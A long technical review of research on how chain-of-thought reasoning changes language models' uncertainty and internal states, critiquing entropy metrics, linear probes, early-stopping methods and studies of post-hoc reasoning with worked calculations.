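This could explain some of the losses on ARC-Challenge. Liu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on the same benchmark, and both scored higher with step-by-step reasoning. Llama scored 85.3% with reasoning and 79.5% without, and Mistral scored 76.5% and 73.6%. They obtained the answers differently, letting the model reason and then appending the words "So the best answer letter choice is". Vera's scores for Llama were 45.0% with reasoning and 55.0% without. Rounding the weights to 4 bits may account for part of the difference, but it would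 not obviously reverse the effect of reasoning.

Vera's scoring counts an output as wrong if it doesn't contain a single valid letter. Random guessing would score 20% on AQUA-RAT, which has five options, yet Mistral scored 6.5% with the direct prompt and 13.0% with the step-by-step prompt, and Llama fell to 14.5%. Scores this low suggest that many outputs were marked wrong for their format, not their mathematics. Vera lists this as a possible explanation, along with genuine interference from reasoning, but the data don't distinguish between the two.

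Vera concedes most of the point about timing. In the later version, Vera describes the findings as correlational, says that a reading at one position may miss what happens after the first token, and calls for recording states at several fixed points, such as directly after an "Answer:" label. Comparing the states at the same label before and after the reasoning would come much closer to measuring what reasoning changes.

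### Uncertainty about words and uncertainty about answers

Vera's metric is based on next-token entropy, so it can rate a model that has no answer as more decided than one that does. Suppose one model is certain to answer 12 but is equally likely to begin its reply with "The", "So" or "Twelve". Its next-token entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. A second model has no answer but always begins with "Let's", so its next-token entropy is 0.

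The problem affects the two main prompts unequally. After "Answer:", the next token is often part of the answer, so the entropy partly reflects uncertainty about the answer. After an instruction to reason, the next token is usually an opening word, so the entropy mostly reflects how many ways the response could begin. Llama's entropy of 4.53 bits on GSM8K is equivalent to about 23 equally likely openings, which is compatible with getting 79.5% of the questions right. Comparing the two prompts therefore roughly compares uncertainty about the answer with variety in phrasing.

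Vera accepts this too, and warns that the wording near the end of a prompt can shift the entropy for reasons unrelated to a question's difficulty. The proposed fix for multiple-choice questions is option-normalised entropy, which uses only the probabilities of the option letters. If pᵢ is the probability of letter i, the calculation first rescales the letters so that they add up to 1, and then takes the entropy:

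qᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ  H = −Σ qᵢ log₂ qᵢ

Suppose a model puts 0.90 on the word "Let", 0.06 on A, 0.02 on B and 0.01 each on C and D. Its full entropy is only 0.63 bits, because "Let" is so likely. When the letters' probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and their entropy is 1.57 bits out of a possible 2. The answer is therefore still quite uncertain, even though the first word is fairly predictable. Vera also suggests recording the gap between the logits of the two leading options.

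Neither figure exists for this study, because Vera saved the total entropy for each question but not the probabilities of the individual letters. Vera also says entropy logs are missing for some of Qwen's direct-answer runs, although the main results table gives a value for every cell.

Option-normalised entropy would also have limits. It doesn't apply to GSM8K, where the answer can be any number. When the prompt asks for reasoning, the option letters may have very little probability in total, so small preferences for one letter over another, like those Sosis found in forced answers, could dominate the result. It would still describe the answer the model leans towards before reasoning, so tracking the effect of reasoning requires measuring answer entropy at successive points along the chain.

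### What the probes predict

A hidden state in Mistral-7B contains 4,096 numbers, so the five layers that Vera recorded in the first version give about 20,000 features for only 200 questions. With so many features, a linear probe can usually find some combination that fits the training questions perfectly by chance. Vera trained on 60% of the questions, used 20% to choose settings and tested on the remaining 40 questions. The probes did overfit. AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 on the training questions in every cell, but ranged from 0.46 to 0.86 on the test questions.

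To check for spurious results, Vera also trained probes on shuffled labels, which contain nothing to learn. These probes should have scored about 0.5, but they scored between 0.49 and 0.60, so a score of 0.60 in a single cell is weak evidence. Some cells also have very few correct answers. With the direct prompt, Mistral answered 13 of 200 AQUA-RAT questions correctly, so a typical test set has two or three correct answers, and Vera could not compute a confidence interval for that cell.

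For the step-by-step prompt, the AUROC figures in the main results differ from those in the robustness check. The probes beat chance for Qwen on ARC-Challenge in both. They beat chance for Llama on AQUA-RAT and Qwen on GSM8K only in the main results, and for Mistral on AQUA-RAT only in the robustness check. The first version's main probe result, an AUROC of 0.65 for Mistral on GSM8K with the same prompt, fell to 0.56 in the later version, with an interval that includes chance.

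In the robustness check, the probes did better with the direct prompt in seven of the nine cells, averaging 0.69 compared with 0.57. This conflicts with the suggestion in the first version that a step-by-step prompt adds information about success to the state. A simple explanation is that with the direct prompt, the model is about to answer, and most of what will make it right or wrong is already in place. With the step-by-step prompt, success depends on calculations the model hasn't yet done, and a linear probe can't do them in advance. Probes on states from later in the reasoning would be a fairer test of whether reasoning makes success easier to predict.

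Probes that Vera trained with one prompt generally did worse when tested with another. Vera interprets this as a shift in how the model represents the relevant information, but the labels also change between prompts. Llama got 19.0% of GSM8K questions right with one prompt and 79.5% with the other, so at least 121 of the 200 questions must have changed from wrong to right. A probe trained to identify questions that Llama can answer immediately may not identify those it can solve by writing out its reasoning, even if the model represents everything in the same way. A probe that barely works with its own prompt has also learned little that could transfer to another.

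Vera claims that "knowing is not the same as committing", based on results such as Qwen's on ARC-Challenge, where accuracy fell from 81% to 52% under the step-by-step prompt while the probe still predicted correctness fairly well. Vera takes this to mean that the information was inside the model but didn't reach the answer. However, the probe predicts whether the model's answer will be right, not what the right answer is. It could do so even if the model never had the right answer, because Qwen's hidden states could encode that a question is hard, or of a type on which the output tends to break the required format.

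The same confusion appears in the first version, which compared the probe's accuracy of 66% with the model's accuracy of 53% and concluded that information had been lost. A probe that always predicted success would also score 53%. The 13-point improvement over that baseline shows that the state contains some information about which answers will be right, but not that the model had correct answers it failed to give. A probe for the correct option would test that claim more directly.

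### Predicting when reasoning will help

Vera suggests using measurements like these to decide whether a model should reason at all, since they are available before it writes anything. Liu and colleagues built a working system for this decision, using a simpler measure that they call a token signature. They give the model a question with no instruction about how to answer, and record the probability it assigns to each of the first 50 tokens it writes. They then compute the Spearman correlation between probability and position, which compares ranks:

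ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

Here dᵢ is the difference between a token's rank by probability and its rank by position, and n is the number of tokens. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, only the first two are out of order, so ρ is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. When ρ is positive, the model tends to become more confident as it writes, and Liu and colleagues predict that chain of thought will help.

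Researchers tested four models of up to 8 billion parameters on 14 benchmarks, giving 56 combinations. In 39 of them (69.6%), averaging the correlations of individual questions correctly predicted whether reasoning would bring a significant gain. The prediction was correct in 50 combinations (89.3%) when they first averaged the probabilities at each position and then computed one correlation for the whole benchmark.

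Reasoning brought a significant gain in only 21 of the 56 cases, so always predicting no gain would be right 62.5% of the time, not far below the accuracy of the weaker version of the measure. Predicting a gain only on the mathematical and symbolic benchmarks would be right in 45 cases, five fewer than the stronger version. That advantage comes largely from cases where models differ on the same task. On a set of deduction problems called ContextHub, reasoning raised the accuracy of two Llama models by about 20 points but lowered it for Mistral and Phi-3.5, and the sign of the correlation matched the direction of the change in all four. However, Liu and colleagues chose the 50-token window because it gave the best predictions on these same benchmarks, which probably inflates the result a little.

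The measure works much less well for individual questions. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on 50 questions per benchmark to choose between reasoning and a direct answer. This used 39.1% fewer tokens than always reasoning, with nearly the accuracy of the better option. But judging by the token counts, the classifier seems to have mostly made one choice per benchmark. For Llama-3.2-3B, token use almost exactly matched that of always reasoning on seven benchmarks and that of always answering directly on three others. Vera's entropy also distinguishes between conditions better than between individual questions.

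A token signature covers the first 50 tokens, about 28% of a typical response, so it isn't strictly a measurement of the pre-reasoning state either. A model given a bare arithmetic problem often starts working through it without being asked. Rising confidence could be an early sign that the written steps are making later ones easier to predict. This effect might not be detectable from the pre-reasoning state alone.

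### Entropy inside the layers

Vera's entropy comes from the last layer only. In *Entropy-Lens*, Ali, Caso and colleagues (2025) computed entropy at every layer using the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from a middle layer into next-token probabilities as if it had come from the last layer. This gives each token an entropy profile, with one number per layer. They describe a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as the model expanding its set of candidate tokens, and a fall as the model pruning that set. To justify these terms, they counted how many of the most probable tokens were needed to reach a total probability of 60%. Changes in that count correlated with changes in entropy at 0.74 to 0.88.

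The entropy profiles differ by model family. In GPT models, entropy starts high and gradually falls. In Llama models, it starts low, rises and stays high through a long middle stretch, then falls near the end. Such differences make it less surprising that the same instruction moved Vera's metric in opposite directions in Mistral and Llama, though Ali and colleagues did not test that comparison.

The profile also holds information that the last layer lacks. A simple classifier used Gemma-2-2B's profiles to identify whether the model was continuing a story, counting the story's words or finding its main idea. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 with all layers and 0.77 with the last layer alone. A later method, *TriLens* (2026), computes separate entropies for the attention and neural-network parts of each layer to detect false statements.

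To test whether the expansion steps matter, Ali and colleagues removed the layers with the largest rises or falls in entropy while models answered multiple-choice questions. In the Llama models, removing the one layer with the largest rise reduced accuracy to chance. In one Gemma model, the layers with the largest falls mattered more. They compared these results with removing random layers, which doesn't control for depth. If the largest rise in Llama comes early, as its entropy profile suggests, the drop in accuracy may show only that the model depends heavily on its early layers.

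The lens still measures uncertainty about the next token, so it has the same problem with wording as Vera's metric. Ali and colleagues' results indicate how large that problem may be. The classifier used the profiles to tell whether a model was writing a poem, a scientific piece or a chat log, and its AUROC was at least 0.966, but it reached only 0.67 to 0.74 when telling correct from incorrect answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

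## Does the model's uncertainty about its answer fall as it reasons, and is that progress?

Vera's entropy figures come from a single point before the model starts reasoning. To find out whether a model becomes more certain of its answer as it reasons, researchers have to measure answer entropy repeatedly along the chain of thought. They generally find that it falls, sometimes abruptly. Whether the fall brings the model closer to the right answer depends on the model and the task, and some of the findings on this depend on how the researchers estimated the entropy.

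### Measuring answer entropy along a chain

Next-token entropy takes almost no extra computation to record, but during reasoning it mostly reflects how predictable the wording is. A model that has just written "12 × 12 =" is almost certain to write 144 next, so its next-token entropy is close to 0, even if its final answer is still highly uncertain.

Answer entropy takes extra runs. The cheaper method is to force an answer at each cut. Two of the studies below compute the next-token entropy at each token of the answer and take the mean,

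H = (1/m) Σ Hⱼ

where m is the number of tokens in the answer and Hⱼ is the entropy over the whole vocabulary at the jth token. This is not quite the entropy over possible answers. Suppose a model is torn equally between 204 and 117, and each digit is one token. The first digit has 1 bit of entropy and the other two have none, because the first digit gives them away. The mean is a third of a bit, although the model is choosing between two equally likely answers. Answers with more tokens can therefore look more certain than they are. A model that hesitates between "1/2" and "0.5" looks uncertain, although the two answers are the same.

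The more compute-intensive method samples continuations and uses them to estimate the entropy of the outcome distribution. With 16 continuations, an answer whose true probability is 2% will be missing from the sample 72% of the time, so the estimated entropy tends to be too low.

The martingale property guarantees that the entropy of the outcome distribution falls on average, so only a fall in the entropy of forced answers is a finding in itself.

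### Chains that end correctly and chains that don't

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (Guo, 2025) compared the two kinds of chain on nearly 5,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition math problems. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the solutions, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, read each one step by step. After every step, Guo fed Qwen3-8B the correct answer token by token and recorded the mean entropy of its predictions at those positions.

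This entropy fell steadily in chains that ended correctly. In chains that ended wrongly, it stayed flat or rose in the subjects with low accuracy. In the easier subjects, it sometimes fell in the wrong chains too, but stayed higher than in the correct ones. In solutions written by people, it fell steeply in the first few steps and changed little afterwards. Guo suggests that people narrow down the possible answers early and then fill in the details, while models narrow them down gradually.

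However, the right and wrong chains come from different problems, so the comparison may partly be between easy problems and hard ones. Wrong chains were also longer, which Guo takes as a sign that more steps don't necessarily help. But the human solutions are also longer in the harder subjects, averaging 7 steps in precalculus, where Qwen2.5-32B got 63% right, and 4 in algebra, where it got 95% right. Comparing right and wrong chains for the same problem would remove the difference in difficulty.

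Guo's appendix raises a more serious doubt. It reports cross-entropy, the average of −log p for the correct answer's tokens, which, unlike entropy, falls only when those tokens become more probable. Cross-entropy did not consistently separate right chains from wrong ones, and it was often lower in the wrong ones. So although Qwen3-8B's predictions became more concentrated as it read correct chains, it did not reliably give the correct answer more probability than it did on wrong chains. This is hard to reconcile with Guo's description of the fall in entropy as information about the correct answer.

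Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, use the probability of the correct answer from the start. They define the information gain of step j as

gain = E[log p(Y | Xⱼ)] − E[log p(Y | Xⱼ₋₁)]

where Y is the correct answer, Xⱼ is the chain up to and including step j, and E is an average over problems. The probabilities come from a "supervisor", a separate language model that they train to predict the correct answer from unfinished chains. They prove, under their assumptions, that if a model comes to an operation that it never learned in training, neither that step nor any later one adds information about the correct answer.

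In one test, Llama-3-8B had to compute 3x, then 2y, then 3x + 2y, for numbers below 100,000. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time. The information gain was 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027, so it was correctly lowest for the addition, where Llama made the most errors. Ton and colleagues compared this with a classifier that reads the unfinished chain and predicts whether the final answer will be right. Its average prediction was 0.24 after every step, because Llama mostly failed when one number was large and the other small, and the classifier could make its prediction from the question alone.

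They also tested the method on PRM800K, a set of model-written solutions to MATH problems in which people had labelled every step as good, bad or neutral. The average gain was 0.168 for good steps, 0.058 for bad ones and −0.011 for neutral ones. The measure was less reliable for individual steps. With the best threshold, it flagged 84% of the bad steps but also 37% of the good ones. The classifier flagged 55% of the bad steps and 18% of the good ones.

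Ton and colleagues measure usable information rather than strict mutual information, so the result depends on which model reads the text. A supervisor model that can already add gains no information from a correct addition, so a low gain can mean either that the step was wrong or that the supervisor could already predict it. Like Guo's entropy, this measures what another model can extract from the text, which may differ from what the hidden states of the model that wrote it contain.

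### Information peaks at "Wait"

Hidden states are the subject of Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*. At each token of a chain, they compared the model's hidden state with the one it computes when it reads only the correct answer. They used the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, a measure of statistical dependence, as a stand-in for mutual information. On MATH problems the measure stayed low for most of the chain and occasionally shot up. They define a peak as any value greater than

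Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of the chain's values lie below Q₁ and three quarters lie below Q₃. In six reasoning models, peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens. When Qian and colleagues converted the hidden states at the peaks into the tokens they favoured, the most common included "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

This standard rule for finding outliers flags some values in almost any data. About 0.35% of values from a normal distribution would count as peaks. The rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0.51%, is barely above that, while the rate for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 4.8%, is clearly above it. The chains averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests the researchers cut them off at 512. Reasoning models often write several thousand tokens on such problems, so the peaks probably come from early in the reasoning.

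The base models of these reasoning models also had peaks, but weaker ones. On average, the peaks were 3.4 interquartile ranges (Q₃ − Q₁) above the median in Llama-3.1-8B and 4.5 in its reasoning version. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B and its reasoning version, the figures were 2.6 and 2.8.

Qian and colleagues use two theorems to connect the peaks to accuracy. The theorems bound a model's error rate by the total information that its hidden states carry about the answer. Each token adds to that total only the information that earlier states did not already provide. The peaks are measured without subtracting this earlier information, so a peak could consist entirely of information that was already there. It is also unclear why a model that had just gained information about the answer would lose most of it at the next token, as the sharp spikes would imply.

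They also prevented a model from writing the words found at peaks, and its accuracy on mathematics dropped considerably. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen other tokens made little difference. But a reasoning model uses "So" and "Wait" constantly and would rarely use most of the tokens in its vocabulary, so a better control would block words it uses equally often. The experiment does suggest that these words help, but they may help because of the text they lead the model to write next, not because of any information in the hidden state that produced them.

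Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, tested the effect of such words. They took failed attempts by two Qwen3 base models, cut them off at various points, and inserted a short doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" without saying what was wrong. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer. Resampling the rest of a chain from near its end almost never helped, but inserting a doubt there still corrected some attempts. The experiment used only failed attempts, so it can't show how many correct ones the same words would have made wrong.

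Models' unprompted doubts were usually misplaced. Kim and colleagues examined corrections in four reasoning models that began from a doubt rather than a visible error. On average, only 24.4% of these corrections came in chains that had gone wrong. They also cite d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's finding that "Wait" tends to appear where next-token entropy is high. A "Wait" is therefore weak evidence of an error, and it would be surprising if information about the correct answer peaked there.

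Their explanation overstates the importance of putting doubt into words. They say internal doubt has no effect until the model writes it down, because each new token depends only on the tokens before it. But attention also gives later positions access to the hidden states at earlier ones, so an unwritten doubt could still influence the reasoning. Writing it down may make it much more effective.

### A sudden drop

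*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of answer entropy in long chains. The researchers gave three reasoning models 100 problems in mathematics, science, coding and logic. Every 128 tokens, they forced the model to answer and computed the mean entropy of the answer's tokens. They describe an "uncertainty region", where entropy is high and fewer than 20% of forced answers are correct, followed by an abrupt drop in entropy and a "confidence region", where more than 60% are correct.

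The drop in uncertainty came 30–34% of the way through the chain on easy problems and 52–56% of the way through on hard ones. Chains with a later drop were less likely to reach a correct answer, with correlations between −0.26 and −0.45.

The average curve makes the change look more abrupt than it is in many individual chains. Xu and colleagues aligned the chains at the point where each one's entropy fell most sharply, then averaged them. Every noisy curve has a largest drop somewhere, so this would produce a step even from pure noise. Noise would not also make accuracy jump at the same point, so there is a real change. But when they classified individual chains from a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 problems, only 36% switched to the confident phase once and stayed there. Another 63% returned to the uncertain phase at least once, and 1% never became confident. A single uncertain reading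 counted as a return, so some of the 63% may have wavered only briefly.

Xu and colleagues use CUSUM (cumulative sum) to detect the switch while a model is still writing. E. S. Page introduced this method in 1954 to detect a change in a stream of measurements.

1. From sample chains, estimate how often each entropy value occurs in the uncertain phase, f₀, and in the confident phase, f₁.
2. For each new entropy reading Hᵢ, compute Zᵢ = log(f₁(Hᵢ) / f₀(Hᵢ)). This is positive if the reading is more typical of the confident phase and negative if it is more typical of the uncertain one.
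3. Add it to a running score that can't go below zero: Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + Zᵢ), starting from S₀ = 0.
4. Stop the reasoning when the score reaches a threshold h.

Suppose low readings are four times as common in the confident phase, and high readings are four times as common in the uncertain one. With natural logarithms, a low reading then adds 1.39 to the score and a high reading subtracts 1.39. For the sequence high, low, high, low, low, low, the score goes 0, 1.39, 0, 1.39, 2.77, 4.16. With a threshold of 4, the reasoning stops at the sixth reading. The first low reading has no lasting effect because the next high reading cancels it.

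A confident forced answer in the middle of a chain is often temporary. Among the chains that went back and forth, full reasoning was right 55.6% of the time and CUSUM 54.1%, while a rival method that stops as soon as one forced answer looks confident enough was right 41.0% of the time.

If readings were independent, a threshold of 35 would give a false alarm less than once in 10¹⁵ readings. Xu and colleagues nevertheless set thresholds of 35, 65 and 125 for their three models. By their formula, the stop then comes about 40 to 95 readings, or 5,000 to 12,000 tokens, after the switch. They explain that accuracy keeps improving for about 20 readings after entropy falls, so the answer is not yet reliable when entropy first becomes low. Across three models and three benchmarks, the method shortened the average chain from about 13,800 tokens to 12,400, and accuracy fell from 64.3% to 63.1%.

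Some chains also settle on wrong answers. On AIME 2025, chains that entered the confident phase and ended with a wrong answer averaged 19,210 tokens, compared with 7,516 for those that ended with a correct one. Stopping the wrong chains early saved tokens but did not correct any of their answers.

### When does surer mean righter?

Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues base their proof that falling entropy does not guarantee progress on a short counterexample. A model gives the right answer and a wrong one 50% each. It then writes one of two tokens with equal probability. After one, the right answer has a probability of 90%, and after the other it has 10%. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits in both cases, so the model always becomes surer. The average probability of the right answer stays at 50%. Its average log-probability changes by

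½ ln(0.9 / 0.5) + ½ ln(0.1 / 0.5) = ½ ln 0.36 ≈ −0.51

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Logarithms penalise the fall from 50% to 10% more than they reward the rise from 50% to 90%.

Their Stepwise Informativeness Assumption excludes such cases. It requires the average of log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) to be positive over all steps at which answer entropy falls, where pₖ is the probability of a correct answer after step k. Individual steps may still make a correct answer less likely, and the assumption does not restrict steps at which entropy rises or stays the same.

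The assumption is more demanding than it looks if pₖ comes from sampled continuations. Averaged over all possible next steps, the probability of the right answer then stays where it is. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so

E[log pₖ] ≤ log E[pₖ] = log pₖ₋₁

The log-probability of the right answer cannot rise when averaged over every possible next step, however good the model is. The assumption can still hold, but only if the gains at steps where entropy falls are matched or exceeded overall by losses at the other steps.

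Suppose a model choosing between two answers has a 90% chance of ending at the right one. Its next step either raises this to 99%, which happens 82% of the time, or lowers it to 50%. In the first case, entropy falls and the log-probability of the right answer rises by 0.10 nats. In the second, entropy rises and the log-probability falls by 0.59 nats. The assumption holds here because the model already favoured the right answer, even though the log-probability falls by 0.03 nats on average. With only two possible answers, entropy falls exactly when the gap between their probabilities widens, whichever answer leads, so whether the assumption holds depends largely on how often the leading answer is right.

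The paper's appendix confirms that this applies to the experiments. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues estimate the probabilities from 16 sampled continuations at each cut. Testing the assumption itself would take too much computation, so they instead calculate, for each chain, the correlation across cuts between answer entropy and −log p of the correct answer. A positive coefficient means that the correct answer tends to become more probable as entropy falls.

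The table gives the average coefficients for their sixteen models. An arrow points from a base model, trained only to predict text, to the version its developers then trained to follow instructions. SVAMP is a set of simple arithmetic word problems, and ARC is the set of science questions.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | ARC | MATH (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | −0.53 → 0.52 | 0.17 → 0.46 | −0.21 → 0.58 | −0.56 → 0.21 |
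| Gemma-2-9B | −0.30 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.47 | −0.10 → 0.79 | −0.62 → 0.51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.36 → 0.58 | 0.42 → 0.40 | −0.37 → 0.55 | −0.20 → 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.32 → 0.76 | 0.34 → 0.77 | −0.03 → 0.71 | −0.39 → 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.68 → 0.74 | 0.60 → 0.84 | 0.34 → 0.67 | −0.10 → 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 → 0.87 | 0.66 → 0.93 | 0.70 → 0.85 | 0.29 → 0.73 |
| Yi-1.5-34B (base only) | −0.01 | 0.27 | 0.51 | −0.23 |
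| DeepSeek-Chat-7B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.14 | −0.13 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

The coefficient is higher after instruction training in 23 of the 24 comparisons. On GSM8K, Gemma-2-9B's coefficient rises from −0.30 to 0.64. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues conclude that certainty comes to track correctness through training on correct reasoning, not through text prediction alone. As further evidence, they trained the Gemma-2-2B base model on worked GSM8K solutions, and its coefficient rose from negative to positive. But the Qwen2.5-3B base model scores 0.68 on GSM8K without instruction training. Either something in its earlier training had the same effect, or the coefficient depends on something else.

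Accuracy is one possible explanation. The coefficient is positive when a model's continuations increasingly agree on the right answer, because entropy and −log p fall together, and negative when they increasingly agree on a wrong answer, because entropy falls while −log p rises. A model that is usually right will therefore tend to have a high average coefficient, whatever else is true of its reasoning. Training on worked solutions probably raises accuracy too, so comparing models of equal accuracy would better test whether training affects the coefficient in any other way.

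If none of the 16 continuations gives the correct answer, the estimated p is zero and −log p is infinite. The paper gives no rule for this case, which must be common when weak models attempt hard problems.

The distilled R1 model has one of the highest coefficients on GSM8K, 0.80, and the lowest in the table on MATH, −0.77. Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues attribute the poor results on MATH to problems that exceed the models' abilities, though their MATH problems were all from algebra, the subject in which Guo's solver did best. A simpler explanation for this model is that they limited every generation to 600 tokens and counted any output without a readable answer as a special "null" answer. Reasoning models often need far more than 600 tokens on MATH. In Zhou and colleagues' study, chains from a smaller model of the same family were still running at 4,096. If most continuations reach the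 limit, they are all counted as "null", so entropy is low and the correct answer has almost no probability, which alone would make the coefficient negative. Running the test again with a much higher limit would show how much of the −0.77 is due to the cut-off.

When the researchers shuffled the tokens of each unfinished chain, the distilled model's coefficient on GSM8K fell from 0.80 to 0.02, which rules out the length of the text as an explanation. However, shuffled text is so unlike what a model normally reads that it would probably disrupt any measure of the model's answers.

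### Questions on which people disagree

Treating a fall in uncertainty as progress assumes that the question has one right answer. Suppose 100 people judge whether one sentence follows from another, and 55 say yes, 35 say it is undetermined and 10 say the sentences contradict each other. Their answers have an entropy of 1.34 bits. A model that puts 98% on "yes" and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.16 bits. It agrees with the majority but misrepresents how people understand the sentences, and any reasoning that made it this confident moved its probabilities further from the distribution of human answers.

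In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied this with ChaosNLI, a collection of such questions with 100 human judgments each. Its creators chose questions on which earlier annotators had disagreed or models had gone wrong. Seven reasoning models answered three sets of about 1,500 questions each, before and after reasoning. After reasoning, accuracy, measured as agreement with the most common human answer, rose for all seven models on two of the sets but fell for five of them on the third, MNLI. The model's distribution over the options moved closer to the human distribution in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and question set.

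That improvement in distance is hard to interpret because Chen and colleagues computed the distributions by dividing each option's logit by the sum of the logits, without exponentiating first. For logits of 22, 20 and 18, their method gives 37%, 33% and 30%, but the model actually chooses among these options with probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%. A very confident model can therefore look almost undecided, and reasoning could reduce the distance just by moving these nearly even distributions a little towards the most popular answer. Exponentiating first might show overconfidence instead.

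Their more informative experiment swapped chains of thought between models. Each of the seven models answered after reading a chain from each of the seven, giving 49 pairs of writer and reader per set of questions. An analysis of variance splits the differences among the pairs into a part that depends on which model wrote the chain, a part that depends on which model read it, and a remainder.

On MNLI, the chain determined which option came first, while the probabilities of the other options depended mainly on the model that read the chain. The choice of chain accounted for 99.5% of the variation in accuracy, and different models that read the same chain scored almost the same. But the chain accounted for only 8.7% of the variation in distance to the human distribution, compared with 83.3% for the reading model. For the ranking of the options, the chain accounted for 13.1% and the reading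 model for 71.1%. Chen and colleagues report that this split persists when they convert the logits in the usual way.

These percentages are shares of the variation among the combinations, so they don't show how large the differences were. On MNLI, the models' accuracies after their own reasoning were all between 61% and 69%.

The chain's influence on accuracy also came late. Chen and colleagues cut each chain into ten parts and forced an answer after each. On MNLI, the chain accounted for 4.3% of the variation in accuracy at the halfway point, 38.3% after eight parts, 65.2% after nine and 99.5% at the end. They suggest this is because a chain usually ends by stating its conclusion, which any reader can adopt. The last part may therefore make a model certain just by stating the answer, without showing how plausible the alternatives remain.

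## Has the model already decided before it writes any reasoning?

A model's answer may be fixed before it writes any reasoning. In that case, the chain of thought is post-hoc reasoning, a justification that played no part in producing the answer. Researchers have used probes to look for such answers in the model's internal state before reasoning begins, and have then used steering to test whether what the probes found affects the final answer.

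### Reading the answer at the last prompt token

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, none of them a reasoning model. The models answered four kinds of yes/no questions: whether a sentence contains an anachronism, such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima in the Second World War (Anachronisms); whether a statement fits some premises about the order of objects (Logical Deduction); whether an action is acceptable (Social Chemistry); and whether a sentence about sport is plausible (Sports Understanding). Every prompt included four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

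The probe reads the hidden state at that final colon. Using 500 training questions per task, Cox and colleagues averaged the states that preceded a final "yes" (μ₁) and those that preceded a final "no" (μ₀), and took the difference:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

The score for a new question with hidden state x is the cosine of the angle between x and w:

s = (x · w) / (‖x‖ ‖w‖)

A high score predicts "yes". The prompts listed "yes" and "no" as options A and B in random order, so a preference for one letter, like the one Sosis found, can't explain the results. The table gives the range across the five models on 500 test questions per task, except that the gain from reasoning is an average. The last two columns come from experiments that replaced the chain of thought in 50 correct responses for each model and task.

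| Task | Gain in accuracy from reasoning (points) | Probe AUROC | Answers changed by removing the reasoning (%) | Answers changed by misleading reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14 | 52–78 |
| Social Chemistry | −0.2 | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2 | 10–38 |
| Sports Understanding | 9.4 | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52 | 16–54 |
| Logical Deduction | 9.7 | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20 | 18–40 |

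The probe is almost perfect on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helps and weakest on Logical Deduction, where reasoning helps most. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models compute their Logical Deduction answers while writing the reasoning.

That explanation works less well when comparing models within the task. On Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained more from reasoning than any other model (24.2 points), yet its answers were the most predictable (AUROC 0.878). Gemma 2 2B gained nothing, and its answers were the least predictable (0.688). Even with reasoning, the 2B model was right only 62% of the time on a yes/no task, so many of its answers may have been nearly random, and no probe could predict those. A low AUROC can therefore mean either that the model works out its answer in writing or that it never reaches a stable answer.

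Cox and colleagues replaced the reasoning with three dots and "So the best answer is:". In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of answers changed. They treat this as the direct test of whether the answer exists before the chain of thought. But the test forces an answer, so it shows only that the model does not need the text to reach its answer. On Logical Deduction, all 50 of Qwen 2.5 3B's answers stayed the same, although the probe scored only 0.69 for that model. Either the probe missed an answer that was there, or the model computed it at the tokens after the colon. The 50 responses were also all correct, so the sample probably favours questions that are easy to answer without reasoning.

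### Steering towards the wrong answer

To find out whether the direction w affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that a model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the opposite answer as it wrote:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw, for every position t after the prompt

A positive α pushes the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". The researchers increased the strength from 0 in steps of 2, up to a maximum of 20, but in most cases they stopped before 20 because the model no longer gave a readable answer.

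Any large change to the hidden states could damage the model, and a damaged model that guesses between two options will change its answer about half the time. As a control, the researchers steered with random vectors of the same length as w and orthogonal to it. The share of answers these vectors changed levelled off at around 50%, and steering along w was more effective in every case. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the orthogonal vectors affected least.

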